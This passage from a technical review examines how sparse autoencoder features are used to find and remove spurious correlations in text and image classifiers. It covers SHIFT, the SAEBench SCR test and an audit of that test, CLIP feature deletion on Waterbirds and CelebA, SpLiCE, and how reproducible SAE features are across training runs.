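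SAEs might still help people notice a spurious correlation, even if they don't make probes more accurate. In one of the 113 tasks, telling AI-written text from human text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature with an AUC of 0.82 that mostly responded to full stops. In the dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They first noticed this through the SAE, but a simpler method would have found it too, since the ordinary logistic regression probe was also most active on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. One remaining advantage is that an SAE probe breaks down into several features that a person can examine separately, while a linear probe gives a single combined direction.

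Their other example concerned CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature was active on many ungrammatical sentences that carried the label "grammatical". When three language models labelled 1,000 sentences by vote, their labels differed from the originals on 25% of them. On these disputed sentences, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the feature must have been less accurate than logistic regression on the undisputed ones.

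### Deleting a spurious feature from a language model

For worst-group accuracy, the more natural use of SAEs is to delete the features that carry the misleading attribute. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) does this for a text classifier with a method called SHIFT. Suppose a classifier identifies a person's profession from a short biography, and profession and gender always go together in its training data. SHIFT finds the SAE features that most influence the classifier, a person inspects them and marks those irrelevant to the task, and the method sets the marked features to zero. This requires no examples that break the correlation, so SHIFT can be used where rebalancing fails for lack of them.

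Karvonen and colleagues turned this into an automatic test called spurious correlation removal (SCR), one of eight in their SAEBench suite. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which uses the same test, describes how it works:

1. Train a linear probe for the intended label on biased data, so that it uses both the intended and the spurious signal.
2. Train another probe on the spurious label, and rank the SAE features by how much they contribute to it.
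3. Set the top k features to zero.
4. Measure the first probe's accuracy on balanced data, without retraining it.

The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the deletion recovers:

(accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy without the bias − accuracy before)

If the biased probe is 60% accurate on balanced data, a probe without the bias is 95% accurate, and deleting features raises the biased probe's accuracy to 72%, the score is 12/35, or 0.34. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested a published SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. It scored 0.17 with ten features deleted and 0.35 with 500 deleted, so deleting 500 features recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to the bias.

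Unlike SHIFT, the automatic version uses a probe to choose the features, and training the probe requires labels for the spurious attribute. Someone with such labels could instead retrain the classifier on a balanced sample, as in last-layer retraining. SCR also measures average accuracy on balanced data, not worst-group accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines outperform SAEs on several of the suite's tasks. Deleting gendered words also does well on the biographies, so success there is not much evidence that the SAE was needed.

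Chanin found further problems with SCR as a way to compare SAEs. When he deleted 500 features, the score fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With ten features, it fell for two of the four SAEs in one test. He also trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features. When he deleted many features, the SAEs that had recovered the known features better tended to score lower. He concluded that nobody should use SCR to evaluate SAEs. Deleting features does still recover accuracy, but a higher score doesn't imply that an SAE has separated concepts more cleanly.

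The same audit supports the probing results. A version of the probing test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 data sets was the most reliable measure Chanin examined, and its score hardly changed between random seeds. The test still distinguished poorly between variants of the same SAE design.

### Deleting features from CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested deleting features on Waterbirds and CelebA. They used CLIP as a ready-made classifier, labelling each image by comparing its code with the codes of phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird". CLIP was not trained on these skewed data sets, so any reliance on backgrounds came from its original training. In their CelebA task, the label is the person's sex and blond hair is the misleading attribute, which reverses the usual task.

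The SAEs had 49,152 features for 768-dimensional activations. The researchers split the training images by whether the misleading attribute was present and selected every feature whose average value was higher by at least a threshold τ when it was. They tuned τ on validation images in two ways. In the strict version, they chose the τ that gave the best combination of overall and worst-group accuracy. In the relaxed version, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to four points.

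| Deletion | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 92.8% | 22.4% | 68.8% |
| SAE features, strict | 81.1% | 93.6% | 24.6% | 69.0% |
| SAE features, relaxed | 86.7% | 94.7% | 36.6% | 70.1% |
| CLIP's own coordinates, relaxed | 80.6% | 93.5% | 22.4% | 68.8% |

The last row is a control. The same selection procedure worked less well on CLIP's original coordinates, and deleting random SAE features had almost no effect. So the SAE isolated hair colour and backgrounds better than the original axes, though there were also 64 times as many SAE units to choose from.

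The gains are modest. Each figure in the table comes from the best combination of layer and SAE, which biases the results in the method's favor. For the SAE rows, there were 58 combinations to choose from on CelebA and 36 on Waterbirds. If the worst group on CelebA is the 180 blond men in the test set, the strict gain is six more photographs classified correctly, and the relaxed gain is 16. On Waterbirds, even the relaxed version leaves worst-group accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Joseph and colleagues suggest that something as diffuse as a background may be easier to isolate in early layers, before the model mixes it with other information.

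An earlier method uses words in place of learned features. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took 15,000 common one- and two-word phrases from image captions and encoded them with CLIP's text encoder. They then described each image by a few of these phrases. With C for the matrix of phrase codes and z for the image's code, SpLiCE finds the non-negative weights w that minimise

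‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

This is the SAE objective with a fixed dictionary, and the solution typically uses 5 to 20 phrases. Every feature has a name from the start, which saves the work of interpreting it. But the names come from the captions CLIP was trained on, so the features are not unsupervised in the original sense.

On Waterbirds, Bhalla and colleagues trained a linear probe on these weights and then deleted "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and any two-word phrase containing "forest". They chose these concepts themselves, knowing that the background was spurious. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 0.48 to 0.60, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 0.98 to 0.97. They did not report accuracy for the two groups with water backgrounds. Landbirds on water are also rare in training, so it is unclear how much worst-group accuracy improved.

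The named concepts may also help someone who doesn't know which features are spurious. In the Waterbirds training images, "bamboo" had the highest weight of any concept for landbirds, averaging 0.0196, compared with 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the validation images, where backgrounds are balanced, the averages were 0.010 for landbirds and 0.008 for waterbirds. Seeing "bamboo" at the top of the list for a class of birds would be a good reason to check the backgrounds.

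Deletion can work without a sparse dictionary. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, split an image model's final code into the contributions of its parts, such as attention heads. They scored each part by how closely it tracked words for locations, including "sea", "forest" and "city", and replaced the contributions of the ten most location-specific parts with their averages over the data set. On a regenerated version of Waterbirds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4%, and DINOv2's from 96.7% to 97.8%. The gain for CLIP was much larger than the one Joseph and colleagues found, though the images and the CLIP model differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Choosing the parts required no group labels.

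| Method | Who or what chose the features to delete | Information behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | A person inspecting each feature | Knowledge of the task |
| SCR in SAEBench | A probe for the spurious attribute | Attribute labels |
| SAEs on CLIP | A difference in average values and a tuned threshold | Attribute labels, and group accuracy on validation images |
| SpLiCE | The researchers, by name | Knowledge that backgrounds were spurious |
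| Deleting parts of an image model | A score based on location words | Words that the researchers supplied |

In every case, the knowledge of which attribute was spurious came from outside the features, as the theory says it must.

### Whether two runs find the same features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations often find different features, which casts doubt on whether those features are the model's real concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30% of features on Llama-3-8B recurred when they changed the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the unstable features still span much the same subspaces in each run. In the terms of the earlier theory, different runs recover much of the same information but represent it along different axes.

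Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on more data brings its features closer to those of a much larger run, but hardly changes probing accuracy. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens and matched the features of the smaller runs to those of the largest. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features matched closely at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Yet single-feature probes had similar accuracy at every size, and were sometimes more accurate with less data. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's true features.

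With synthetic data, researchers know the true features and can check directly whether an SAE recovers them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built larger and more realistic synthetic data in which every concept is a direction by construction. SAE probes performed poorly there too, so concepts that don't fit the SAE's linear form can't fully explain the poor results on language models.

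*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) identified one cause of the instability. In many language models, a few activation values are so large that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how large they are, so it can reconstruct this direction from many different sets of features, and each run ends up with a different one. An L1 penalty is larger for some of these sets than for others, as in the example of the two features at 45 degrees. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%.

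A feature's importance here is how much deleting it worsens the model's predictions. In five of the ten models tested, an average of between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important features failed to recur, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. This matters for improving worst-group accuracy because methods such as SHIFT use the effect of deleting a feature to decide which ones a person should inspect. In the affected models, the features ranked highest for inspection may be mostly artifacts of one training run.

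The correction removes the dominant direction before training the SAE and adds it back afterwards. In the models where important features had been less reproducible than other features, 73% to 99.5% of the 50 most important features then recurred. Probing accuracy, averaged over four text classification tasks, changed by less than one percentage point in every model, though individual changes ranged from −2.4 to +3.1 points.

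Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain the negative probing results of 2025. Gemma-2-9B, the main model in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, was also one of the least affected, with 92% of the top 50 features recurring before any correction. The correction made more difference to targeted edits. Delisle and Tan altered five features to try to change whether a model preferred "is" or "are" without disturbing its response to an unrelated noun. On Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, the success rate rose from 0% with the original ranking to 31.9% when they excluded the affected features from the ranking, and to 37.5% when they retrained the SAE. On GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, the success rate stayed below 10%.
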